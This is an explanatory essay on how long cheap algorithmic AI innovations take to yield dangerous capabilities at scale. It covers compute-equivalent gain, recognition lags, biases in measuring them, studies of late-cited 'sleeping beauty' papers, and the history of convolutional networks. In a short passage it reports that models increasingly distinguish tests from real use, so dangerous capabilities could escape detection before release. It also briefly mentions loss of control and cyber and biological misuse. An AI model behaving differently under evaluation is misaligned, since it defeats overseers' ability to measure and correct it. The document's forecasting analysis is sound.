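# How long cheap algorithmic discoveries in AI take to become dangerous at scale

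## What the lag is and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence improves partly through more computing power and partly through algorithmic innovations, which are architectures, training procedures or scaling rules that get more capability from the same computing power. Researchers found some of the innovations behind today's most capable systems in small, cheap experiments, but the full effect appeared only later, when companies used those innovations to train far larger models. The lag is the time from an innovation's first publication or demonstration to a stated later consequence. Its length matters to anyone who wants warning before a dangerous capability arrives, including governments whose AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power.

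*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, as a method for machine translation. Its models were all trained on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the models in that paper, including side experiments, took about 4×10^19 arithmetic operations in total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives estimates from the research institute Epoch AI for two later language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.9×10^21 operations) and GPT-4 (2.1×10^25). GPT-4, which came out in 2023, therefore took roughly half a million times as much computation as the 2017 experiments. A forecaster wants to know how much of those six years a careful reader of the 2017 paper could have put to use.

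### Training compute and compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the amount of training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion word-pieces therefore takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP, three times Barnett's total for the transformer paper. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and that their compute has grown about fivefold a year.

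Barnett distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations used, from hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. The machine used for the transformer paper had a capacity of about 85 trillion operations per second, so at full speed it could have run all the paper's experiments in five or six days. Some innovations need hardly any operations but a great many chips at once, so whether they count as "cheap" depends on which measure is used. Experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of one model over many processors, used a negligible number of FLOP but ran on hardware with about 600 times the capacity of the transformer machine.

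To compare innovations with each other, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG: how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model that trains on compute C without the new technique.
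2. Measure the (better) performance of a model that trains on the same C with it.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring the old method up to that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the new method reaches some score with 10^20 FLOP and the old one needs 5×10^20, the CEG is 5.

That number may change as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is about the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f grows with C. In their experiments, the LSTM, an older architecture for text, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Someone who judged the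 transformer only by the smallest of these experiments would have underrated it, even if they knew every relevant fact about its design.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more compute, because extra compute tends to help in all domains and many techniques help in only one. Even an accurate CEG also does not identify which new abilities will appear, or which of them to worry about. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once users prompted them to work step by step.

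### Publication, recognition, danger

The history of an innovation has three dates that matter for early warning. One is publication. Another is recognition, the point at which an informed observer could have seen what the innovation would lead to. The last is the dangerous consequence. Usable warning is the time between recognition and danger, which gives a simple identity:

total lag = time to recognition + usable warning

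Some invented numbers show why the total can mislead. Suppose a method appears in 1990, nobody has good grounds to think it important until an experiment in 2009, and a dangerous system based on it arrives in 2010. That is a lag of twenty years with one year of warning. Now suppose a method appears in 2020, its importance is plain by 2021, and the dangerous system arrives in 2023. The lag is only three years, but the warning is two. Evidence that lags are getting shorter is therefore not yet evidence that warning is getting shorter. (If nobody could have recognised the importance before the danger arrived, the warning is zero and the whole lag is time to recognition.)

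The date of recognition is by far the hardest of these to determine. It depends on what someone could have concluded from the evidence available at the time, and hindsight biases estimates toward earlier dates. Multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory, is an example. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not immediately obvious. The multi-query attention paper was public in 2019, but the evidence that would have shown its importance came from larger models. The date also depends on the observer, since a company's staff may see results that it never publishes.

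The recognition date also depends on how sure the observer has to be. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Requiring less evidence moves the recognition date earlier and lengthens the warning, but causes more false alarms. An estimate of usable warning is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how much evidence its author required.

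Here, "dangerous" capabilities are those that enable serious cyber, biological or loss-of-control harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends continued study of whether models with frontier-level offensive cyber skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could power fully autonomous attackers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that AI's improving performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The Singapore Consensus defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence on loss of control concerns component abilities and does not show that current systems could bring about a full loss of control.

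The lag ends when the capability exists, not when somebody gets hurt. The date of an attack depends on the attacker's plans as well as on the technology, and a warning period that ends on the day of the attack is of little use. The date when many people can afford to build the capability also matters. A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post describes the concern that if efficiency improves fast and others can easily copy the improvements, then soon after the leading models can help novices develop bioweapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models themselves.

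### What holds an idea up

A working demonstration is rarely enough for an invention to come into use. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives the example of early light bulbs, which burned out too quickly to be practical, and adds that an invention also needs buyers willing to pay its price. An algorithmic innovation may lack attention, chips, data, supporting methods or money. Which of these is missing matters to a forecaster, because some are much easier to predict than others.

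Attention is the least predictable part of the lag. Some papers go almost uncited for years and then attract a surge of citations. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. No physical constraint holds such a paper back, and a single researcher can pick it up at any time, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

The delay from waiting for cheaper chips is easier to predict. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations that a dollar of AI hardware could buy doubled about every two years, according to GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. At that pace, a method that becomes practical only when computation is 32 times cheaper is about ten years off. Larger budgets can shorten the delay a lot. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a 32-fold increase takes a little over two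 years. If enough chips to scale up the method already exist when someone finds it (a compute overhang), this source of delay disappears.

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short Edge essay, looks at six famous AI successes, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, and suggests that data may have been the bottleneck. At the time of each success, the key algorithm was on average about eighteen years old and the key dataset less than three. But a team that is ready to build something will often collect the data for it, so the dataset will be new whatever the real obstacle was. Google, for example, gathered the text for its 2005 translation system that same year. Forecasters can still watch for large new datasets, because their release is public.

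Supporting methods are harder to watch for, because the missing method may not have been invented yet or may come from a seemingly unrelated part of the field. An old idea can therefore become important without any new work on the idea itself. Ho and colleagues recount how the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt an early network for reading handwritten digits, kept it at its original size, and cut its error rate by 60% just by using training techniques from later decades.

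Spending on AI is visible, but it follows companies' decisions rather than a trend. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Companies announce investments on that scale, which helps forecasters, but they can also double a budget within months or cut it sharply if revenue disappoints.

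These obstacles affect different terms of the identity. The time an idea spends without attention is, almost by definition, part of the time to recognition, and gives no warning. A shortage of chips or money can come after recognition, when informed people already know what the method would do at scale but can't yet get the resources to run it, and those years are usable warning. But a shortage of chips can also prevent anyone from running the experiment that would reveal the value of a scale-dependent innovation. A ten-year shortage might therefore provide anywhere from almost no warning to ten years of it.

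### How measurements go wrong

People who study lags tend to start from a famous success and trace it back to its origin, so they count only successes. Suppose a hundred papers in one year report equally promising results at small scale, and four of them turn out to matter. A historian of those four finds an early sign every time and concludes that warning was available, but an observer who raised the alarm at every such sign would have been wrong 96 times. The six cases in the Edge essay have this problem because they are the most publicised advances of their period. Barnett acknowledges a related problem. His catalogue covers 36 innovations that made it into two well-known families of open models, and it counts only the experiments in the final papers, so it omits the computation researchers spent on dead ends. Roots of Progress gives the general reason, which is that an invention with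 no market is unlikely to appear in history books.

Recent ideas cause a different error. Suppose half of all important ideas take two years to have their effect and half take twelve, and that this never changes. In late 2026, an observer sees both kinds among ideas from 2010 and calculates an average lag of seven years. Among ideas from 2020, the observer sees only the fast half, because the slow half will not have its effect until 2032, so the average is two years and lags seem to have shortened when they have not.

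Statisticians call this right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could appear in that sample only by dying in less than 16 days, while the limit for someone whose symptoms began on 31 March was 5 days. The later group therefore shows a shorter average time to death even if the disease has not changed. For lags, part of the remedy is to include only ideas that are at least, say, five years old, and only lags of under five years, so that all the ideas are compared over the same period. Even then, no statistical method can estimate what share of cases takes longer than the longest observable delay without further assumptions, because the sample contains no information about that share.

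The error can be large. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, re-examined a much-publicised finding that patents became less disruptive between 1980 and 2010. They traced 88% of the decline to the data leaving out all citations to pre-1976 patents. Those missing records were at the early end of the period, but they produced the same sort of false trend.

Finally, the end date is a choice, and the measured lag depends on it. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer and reported record scores for English-to-German and English-to-French translation in the same paper. If the consequence is a benchmark record, the lag is zero. If it is a mass-market product, ChatGPT in late 2022 gives a lag of about five years. If it is harm, the end date might be when state-associated groups began using AI tools in cyber operations, as Bengio and colleagues report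 they now do, and the lag is longer still. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that people often confuse ongoing research with its effects on the world, and he treats mass adoption as a separate time scale. Ending older cases at a product and newer ones at a benchmark could make lags seem to shrink when they haven't.

For questions about warning, the right end date is when the dangerous capability appears, but even that date can be recorded too late. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The recorded date would then fall after the true one, and the warning would look longer than it was.

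## How often science recognises important papers late

People get no warning during the years when an idea is ignored. How much of a typical lag those years take up depends partly on how often science overlooks important work. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publication records, have tried to count overlooked papers using citations. A paper gains a citation whenever a later paper lists it as a reference, so yearly citation counts are a rough record of attention.

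### From delayed recognition to sleeping beauties

Gregor Mendel described his experiments on plant heredity in 1865, and other scientists took 34 years to recognise their importance. Eugene Garfield, an information scientist who owned the Science Citation Index (then the only database of citations), wanted to find more cases like Mendel's. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), he first used the term "delayed recognition" in 1980, asked readers of his magazine to send in examples, and checked their suggestions against his data. By 1990 he counted a paper as a case of delayed recognition if it had at most ten citations ten years after publication and ten times as many by year twenty. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Garfield, 1990) presented six possible cases, two from readers and four from the database.

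The term "sleeping beauty" comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, who searched about 20 million articles for papers that went from obscurity to sudden popularity. He used three measures:

- Length of sleep is the number of years in which a paper attracts almost no citations. He tried periods of five to ten years.
- Depth of sleep is the average number of citations per year over that period. At most one a year is a deep sleep, and between one and two is a less deep one.
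- Intensity of awakening is the number of citations in the four years that follow.

Of about a million articles from 1988, only 48 had a deep sleep of ten years and then collected more than 20 citations in the next four. Across all the periods, the number of sleeping beauties is roughly proportional to s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6), where s is the length of sleep, c_s the citations during it and c_w the citations in the four years after it. Doubling the length of sleep therefore makes cases about 6.5 times rarer, and doubling the citations after it makes them almost 100 times rarer, so neglected papers become famous much less often than they become modestly successful.

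### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan had to choose thresholds for all three measures, and different thresholds would have given different counts. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient B, which can be calculated for any paper. B compares the paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its most-cited year.

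Write c(t) for the citations a paper receives at age t, and m for the age at which it has its best year. The line is

ℓ(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) × t / m

and the coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below it:

B = sum, for t from 0 to m, of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

The division makes a year count for less if the paper already had some attention then, and the "max" prevents division by zero. Here is an invented paper that has its best year, with 20 citations, at age five:

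| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Gap divided by max(1, citations) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The last row adds up to B = 30. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line has a B of 0, and one whose early citations are above the line has a negative B. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the citation curve is furthest from the line. For the invented paper, that is age four, just before its citations jump.

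If a paper has no citations before its best year, the sum simplifies to B = c(m) × (m − 1) / 2. A paper with no citations until its best year at age ten, when it gets eight, has a B of 36. That puts it in the top 1% of the papers that Ke and colleagues examined, where the cut-off is about 33. To reach the top 1,000, a paper needs a B of about 318, which it could get with no citations until its best year at age fifty and just thirteen in that year. A high B can therefore come from a very long wait followed by a modest peak in citations, or from a shorter wait followed by a much higher peak, and B alone doesn't distinguish the two.

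Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences, using citations up to 2011. The values spread over several orders of magnitude, with no gap or bump separating sleeping beauties from normal papers. Twelve of the fifteen papers with the highest values awoke more than fifty years after publication. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption has the highest value and awoke in 2002. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 description of the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, is a founding paper of AI. It ranks lower, with a B of 453, and awoke in 2001.

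### Rare or common?

Garfield eventually came to doubt his own idea of delayed recognition. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) examined 450,000 articles from 1980 and found only 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, that were hardly cited at first but heavily cited later. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Ke and colleagues, however, call sleeping beauties far from exceptional.

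These findings conflict less than they seem to. Glänzel and Garfield counted only papers above a high threshold, so they found few. Ke and colleagues set no threshold and found a continuous range from ordinary papers to extreme cases. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) credits them with raising the estimated share of sleeping beauties at least a hundredfold over van Raan's 0.01%, but without a threshold there is no share to compare. Setting the threshold at the top 1% of papers would make the share 1% by definition, and would count the paper with eight citations in its best year as a sleeping beauty.

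The number of papers counted as recognised late depends heavily on the definition. The count of 60 comes from an earlier paper, *Better late than never*, in which Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs applied four definitions to the same articles and found 77, 29, 60 and 16 cases. The "myth" article describes an initial period of five years, but the 60 papers only had to be obscure for three, and the five-year definition gives 16 cases.

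van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, varied his thresholds systematically for physics, and his counts ranged from 0 to 3,994. Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, used a relative standard: a paper qualified if its citations, smoothed over five years, stayed below 20% of their eventual peak for the first ten years. That produces much higher rates than the absolute standards do.

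| Study | What counts as late recognition | Papers searched | Cases | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 citations in five years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 450,000 | 16 | 0.4 |
| van Raan (2004) | At most 1 a year for ten years, then more than 20 in four years | 1,000,000 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 citation in three years, then as in the top row | 450,000 | 60 | 1.3 |
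| Dey and colleagues | Below 20% of peak for ten years, and at least 20 citations in total | Over 2,000,000 | 5,086 | About 25 |

Which papers count as sleeping beauties depends on the definition. Dey and colleagues applied two rival methods to their 178,383 papers with at least 20 citations. One labelled 169,209 of them (95%) sleeping beauties, which makes the label meaningless. The other labelled 38,570, but these included only 465 of the 5,086 that Dey and colleagues had identified by their own criteria. A random draw of 5,086 papers would have shared about 1,100 with the rival list, so that method and their criteria seem to measure different things, although they take the small overlap to mean that their criteria are stricter.

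Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition illustrates the problem. Mir and Ausloos found that it had 21 citations by 1990, too many to pass Garfield's test, but 16 of them came from Garfield himself. Van Raan's method excludes self-citations, which leaves the paper with ten citations in its first 25 years and then 20 in the four years from 2007. By that method it is a clear sleeping beauty.

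The choice of database can also make a paper falsely appear to have been recognised late, or change the date of its awakening. One of the 60 late papers, from a psychology journal, had been popular since 1981 and had gained more than 2,000 citations by 2000, but nearly all of them were in a separate index for the social sciences. Using the same formula, Ke and colleagues date the awakening of a famous 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen to 1994 in their full database and to 1987 in one that covers only physics journals.

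For early warning, two narrower questions matter more than the overall rate. The easier one is how likely an ignored paper is to succeed later, and Glänzel and Garfield are clearly right that this is rare. Of the papers published in 1980 that had no citations in their first five years, only 0.3% had more than fifteen by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. In engineering and computer science, van Raan found that about one in 3,100 papers that had spent ten years in "deep sleep", with few or no citations, then averaged five or more citations a year over the next ten. He told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will stay that way "simply because they are not interesting". The other question is how many of the papers that turn out to matter were ignored at first, which the computer science data below partly answer.

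### How much of it is chance

A sleeping beauty's awakening could simply be luck, as Burrell (2005) pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, although the name suggests that the paper was good all along and its readers were slow. Simkin and Roychowdhury show how in *A mathematical theory of citing*. In their model, a scientist writing a paper cites a few random papers from the previous year and copies the rest of the references from those papers' lists. About 10% to 15% of citations go to new papers, and the rest are copies. Each citation can lead to more, so a paper's citations may die out or multiply by chance.

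One paper prints two citation histories generated by a random model. It at first presents the first as that of an ordinary paper that followed a fashion and faded, and the second as that of a premature discovery that went unappreciated for a decade.

Their model, however, allows a scientist to cite an old paper only if someone else cited it the year before, so copying can explain late recognition only for papers that were cited every year. It can't explain van Raan's most extreme case, a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory in particle physics. That paper had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four.

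Ke and colleagues tested chance differently. They took the citations among physics papers and shuffled them at random, keeping each paper's total number of citations and the order of publication. The highest B in the shuffled data was 30, against 1,722 in the real data. A model in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have also produced far too few extreme values. In addition, five of the nine physics papers with the highest values are about the same subject, a magnetic effect called double exchange, and all five awoke in 1994. Five independent strokes of luck would hardly arrive in the same year. (Copied reference lists may have helped to spread the citations among them, but something had to make the subject popular first.)

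The growth of science also makes some papers look as if they were recognised late when they weren't. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that total citations grow by about 5% a year. At that rate, a paper that starts with one citation a year and keeps the same share of all citations for fifty years ends up with about eleven a year. Its B is then about 30, close to the top 1%. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages is problematic for this sort of reason. Chance and growth could therefore account for many of the mild cases, but not for B values in the hundreds or thousands.

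### Late recognition in computer science

The 5,086 sleeping beauties that Dey and colleagues found make up 2.85% of the computer science papers with at least 20 citations. Almost a third of them are in algorithms and theory, where 0.69% of all papers became sleeping beauties. The rate was 0.60% in scientific computing, 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition, and 0.21% in artificial intelligence, so late recognition was about a third as common in AI as in theoretical work. Dey and colleagues suggest that researchers in other fields often find uses for general algorithms long after publication.

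Many of the cases are well known to computer scientists. One is a 1973 paper describing the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden causes behind a series of observations. Another is a 1975 paper on representing documents as lists of numbers so that a computer can search them. About one in ten of the sleeping beauties took more than thirty years to be recognised.

Late recognition was also more common among the most successful papers. A quarter of the sleeping beauties eventually had 100 or more citations, compared with less than 11% of all papers in the sample. That works out to about 1,270 sleeping beauties among at most 19,600 papers with 100 or more citations, or at least 6.5%, which is more than twice their share of the whole sample. Age partly explains this, since a sleeping beauty must be over ten years old and has had longer to collect citations. Roughly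 fourteen out of fifteen of these highly cited papers still had a normal start.

These figures could be too high or too low. The relative standard includes papers that were not really obscure, as some of the 5,086 had up to 50 citations in their first ten years. But the data stop in 2011, so no paper from the ten years before that could qualify. Nor would an old paper on neural networks that became popular with the deep learning of the 2010s. The same truncation makes recent lags look short, and it probably excludes a number of the cases most relevant to AI.

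### What awakens a paper

Bibliometricians call the later paper that draws attention to a sleeping beauty its "prince". To identify it, Dey and colleagues looked at the papers that cited the sleeping beauty within three years of its awakening and chose the one that later authors most often cited alongside it. For the Viterbi algorithm, the prince was a 1990 tutorial on speech recognition. The older paper usually offers a general method, which the prince extends or applies.

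A sleeping beauty's new use may be in its own specialty or elsewhere. At one extreme, Dey and colleagues found 77 sleeping beauties that, after awakening, drew citations from only one branch of computer science, mostly natural language and speech. At the other, 77 drew citations from many branches, usually more than twenty, including a method for calculating Fourier series by machine. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B across science as a whole, Ke and colleagues found that about 80% received at least 75% of their citations from other disciplines. For example, an anthropologist's 1977 study of friendships and conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until researchers who study networks adopted its data as a standard test for their algorithms.

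Relying on experts for warning is difficult because the specialists in a paper's original field may understand it well but have no use for it, while the people who could use it don't read that field's journals. Osamu Shimomura's team first reported the green fluorescent protein, which makes a jellyfish glow, in 1962. According to Works in Progress, Shimomura studied it for years and later admitted that he had not known of any use for it. In 1994, Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that it could serve as a marker inside other living organisms, and it is now a routine tool in biology.

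Some papers were recognised late because the equipment needed to test their ideas did not yet exist. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in a 1935 paper that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Physicists debated the paper immediately, and it made a New York Times headline, but citations surged only in the late 1980s, after John Bell had shown in 1964 how to test the question and advances in lasers had made conclusive experiments possible. An observer could have followed the progress of lasers, but nobody could have predicted when Romans's supergravity paper would be recognised, because that depended on someone's memory. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague then remembered the older paper, van Raan thinks probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

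Patent citations are another possible sign, since they show that somebody sees a practical use for a paper. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) finds that, among papers in *Science* and *Nature*, those recognised late had a stronger and longer influence on technology than those recognised promptly. But inventors and scientists mostly neglect different papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculates one beauty coefficient from patent citations and another from citations in other papers, for about 850,000 papers, and the correlation between the two is only 0.09. So patents can reveal interest that doesn't show up in scientific citations, but a surge in one kind of citation is little help in predicting when the other will surge.

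### Can anyone spot them early?

Dey and colleagues trained a program to predict which papers would become sleeping beauties. They gave it fourteen facts about each paper, such as how many authors it had, where it appeared and how widely its citations were spread across fields. They tested it on 2,300 sleeping beauties and 2,300 other papers, all published between 1960 and 1980, using the information available in 1980. The program flagged 1,046 of the sleeping beauties and 380 of the other papers.

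Its precision, the share of flagged papers that really were sleeping beauties, was 1,046 / 1,426, or 73%. Its recall, the share of sleeping beauties that it flagged, was 1,046 / 2,300, or 45%. That sounds quite useful, but half of the papers in the test were sleeping beauties, and in the full data only 2.85% are. If the program keeps the same hit rate and the same false alarm rate (380 / 2,300, or 16.5%), then among 100,000 papers in realistic proportions it does much worse:

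| | Test sample | 100,000 papers at the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping beauties | 2,300 | 2,850 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,046 | 1,296 |
| Other papers | 2,300 | 97,150 |
| Of these, flagged | 380 | 16,051 |
| Precision | 73% | 7.5% |

About twelve out of thirteen alarms would be false. The program would still do 2.6 times better than choosing papers at random, so it could shorten a reading list, but it could not justify drastic action on a particular paper. For half its alarms to be correct at the same recall, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1.3%, less than a tenth of what it achieved. Waiting doesn't help much. With the information available in 1995, recall rises to 65%, but precision at the real rate only reaches about 10%.

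Even 7.5% is too high. The 2.85% rate covers only papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011, and nobody in 1980 knew which papers those would be. Among all two million papers in the collection, the rate is about 0.25%, and if the false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall below 1%. Dey and colleagues describe the 1980 result as a prediction made immediately after publication, but a paper from 1960 was already twenty years old by then. They also trained the program on papers from the same two decades as the papers it judged, so its training data included outcomes that a forecaster in 1980 could not have seen.

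*Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm* (Hu, Chen and Cui, 2023) compares the citation curves of 5,245 highly cited AI papers from 1990 to 2010 with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, a classic sleeping beauty. It uses dynamic time warping, which compares curves that have similar shapes but different timing. It reports 52 sleeping beauties in the closest 1% and 262 in the closest 5%, but these counts are just 1% and 5% of 5,245, so they don't show how common late recognition is in AI. The method can sort past cases quickly, but it doesn't forecast new ones, because it needs citation data up to 2019, by which time the successful papers had already been recognised.

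Programs that read the papers themselves might do better than programs that count citations. Works in Progress suggested in 2023 that AI could search the literature for neglected findings that become valuable in combination, but noted that such tools still produced many useless suggestions. AI systems have improved a lot since then. If they can now do this well, they could warn safety researchers about a neglected method earlier, but they could also help a developer find it. That would shorten the lag by the years the method would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the remaining warning time would depend on how fast the developer could put the method to use.

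### What citations miss

A method can be in heavy use while the paper that introduced it is rarely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introduced principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables in a few. Its citations surged in 2002, but Works in Progress points out that statistics courses had been teaching the technique long before that. The founding papers on Fisher's exact test and on the Monte Carlo method, which produces numerical answers by random sampling, were also cited little while their methods were in heavy use, because people who use a textbook method rarely cite its source. The Monte Carlo paper drew few citations from 1949 to 2004, but scientists had developed the method at Los Alamos for work on nuclear weapons before the paper appeared. A forecaster who used those citations to estimate how long the method took to be noticed would be wrong by decades.

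A paper's citations may therefore rise at a different time from the recognition that matters for warning, which is seeing what the method will lead to. A few informed people may see this long before the citations rise. Citations may also rise before people see it, which is probably the more serious problem for AI. Researchers recognised the transformer paper at once, so no measure of delayed recognition would have singled it out, but its early citations did not show what a far larger model would be able to do. Citations record that researchers find a paper useful, and they may find it useful for translating German when its most important consequence is something else.

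Citation counts also lag behind interest in a paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury note that a paper takes about a year to get from submission to print, so a burst of interest reaches the journals about a year late. Online preprints shorten this delay, but researchers still have to do new work and write it up before their citations appear. The delay hardly matters when recognition takes thirty years, but it is significant if a laboratory can go from a promising experiment to a large training run within months.

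A method that a company keeps secret has no citations. The company's staff could discover it, test it at small scale and use it to train a dangerous model before anyone outside could read about it. The method would be missing from citation data or, if someone else published the same idea years later, would appear there as a new paper that was popular from the start.

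## Convolutional networks: more than twenty years from method to breakthrough

We have to follow a method through its history to see when somebody could have foreseen what it would do at scale, because citation counts can't show this. Convolutional networks are the usual example of a long lag. The method was complete by 1989, and in 2012 it won an image recognition contest by such a margin that most of the field adopted it within a year.

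### How the method works

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one computes a weighted average of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training means adjusting the weights. In a network with several layers this is difficult, because a change to a weight in the middle affects everything after it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that in the 1960s nobody knew how to find the right changes efficiently. Backpropagation finds them as follows:

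1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the right answer.
2. For each weight in the last layer, calculate how much a small change in it would change the error. This number is the gradient.
3. Use the chain rule from calculus to get the gradients of the previous layer from those of the layer just done, and continue back to the first layer.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then go on to the next example.

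The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights the network has. Testing each weight separately would take one forward pass per weight, or 60 million passes per example for the winning network of 2012.

Convolution cuts the number of weights a network needs. In an ordinary layer, every unit has its own weight for every input, whereas a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, on the assumption that an edge or a patch of fur looks the same wherever it is in the picture. The first layer of the 2012 network has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. An ordinary layer with as many units would need about 44 billion. The filters still have to run at every position, which takes around 100 million multiplications per image for this layer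 alone.

### From 1970 to 2012

The discovery of backpropagation can be dated to several different years. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Seppo Linnainmaa first described the efficient version in 1970, without mentioning neural networks, and Paul Werbos applied it to them in 1981. It became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it again in 1986. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a network with a convolutional structure by 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network with backpropagation in 1989. Their network learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 small images, and the training took three days on a workstation.

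The lag to 2012 is therefore 42 years from Linnainmaa, 26 from the 1986 paper, or 23 from LeCun's network. The last figure is the most useful here because nobody had combined the two halves of the method before 1989.

ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs in almost 22,000 categories, came out in 2009. Its creator, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, turned part of it into a yearly contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The main score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) list every entry in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and neither winner was a neural network.

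The 2012 winner, later named AlexNet, was a convolutional network by Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result used additional ImageNet pictures. With only the contest's images, the error was 16.4%. Training one network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

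The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional networks. By 2015 the winning error was 3.57%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%.

### Chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the delay largely on chips. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which split easily into many small calculations that can run at once. The standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled such work badly because they worked through instructions in order and moved data through a single channel to memory. Essays from the early 1980s already argued that neural networks needed massively parallel hardware, and several groups built special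 chips, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Video games created such a market for graphics processors (GPUs), and in the 2000s researchers started using GPUs for neural networks.

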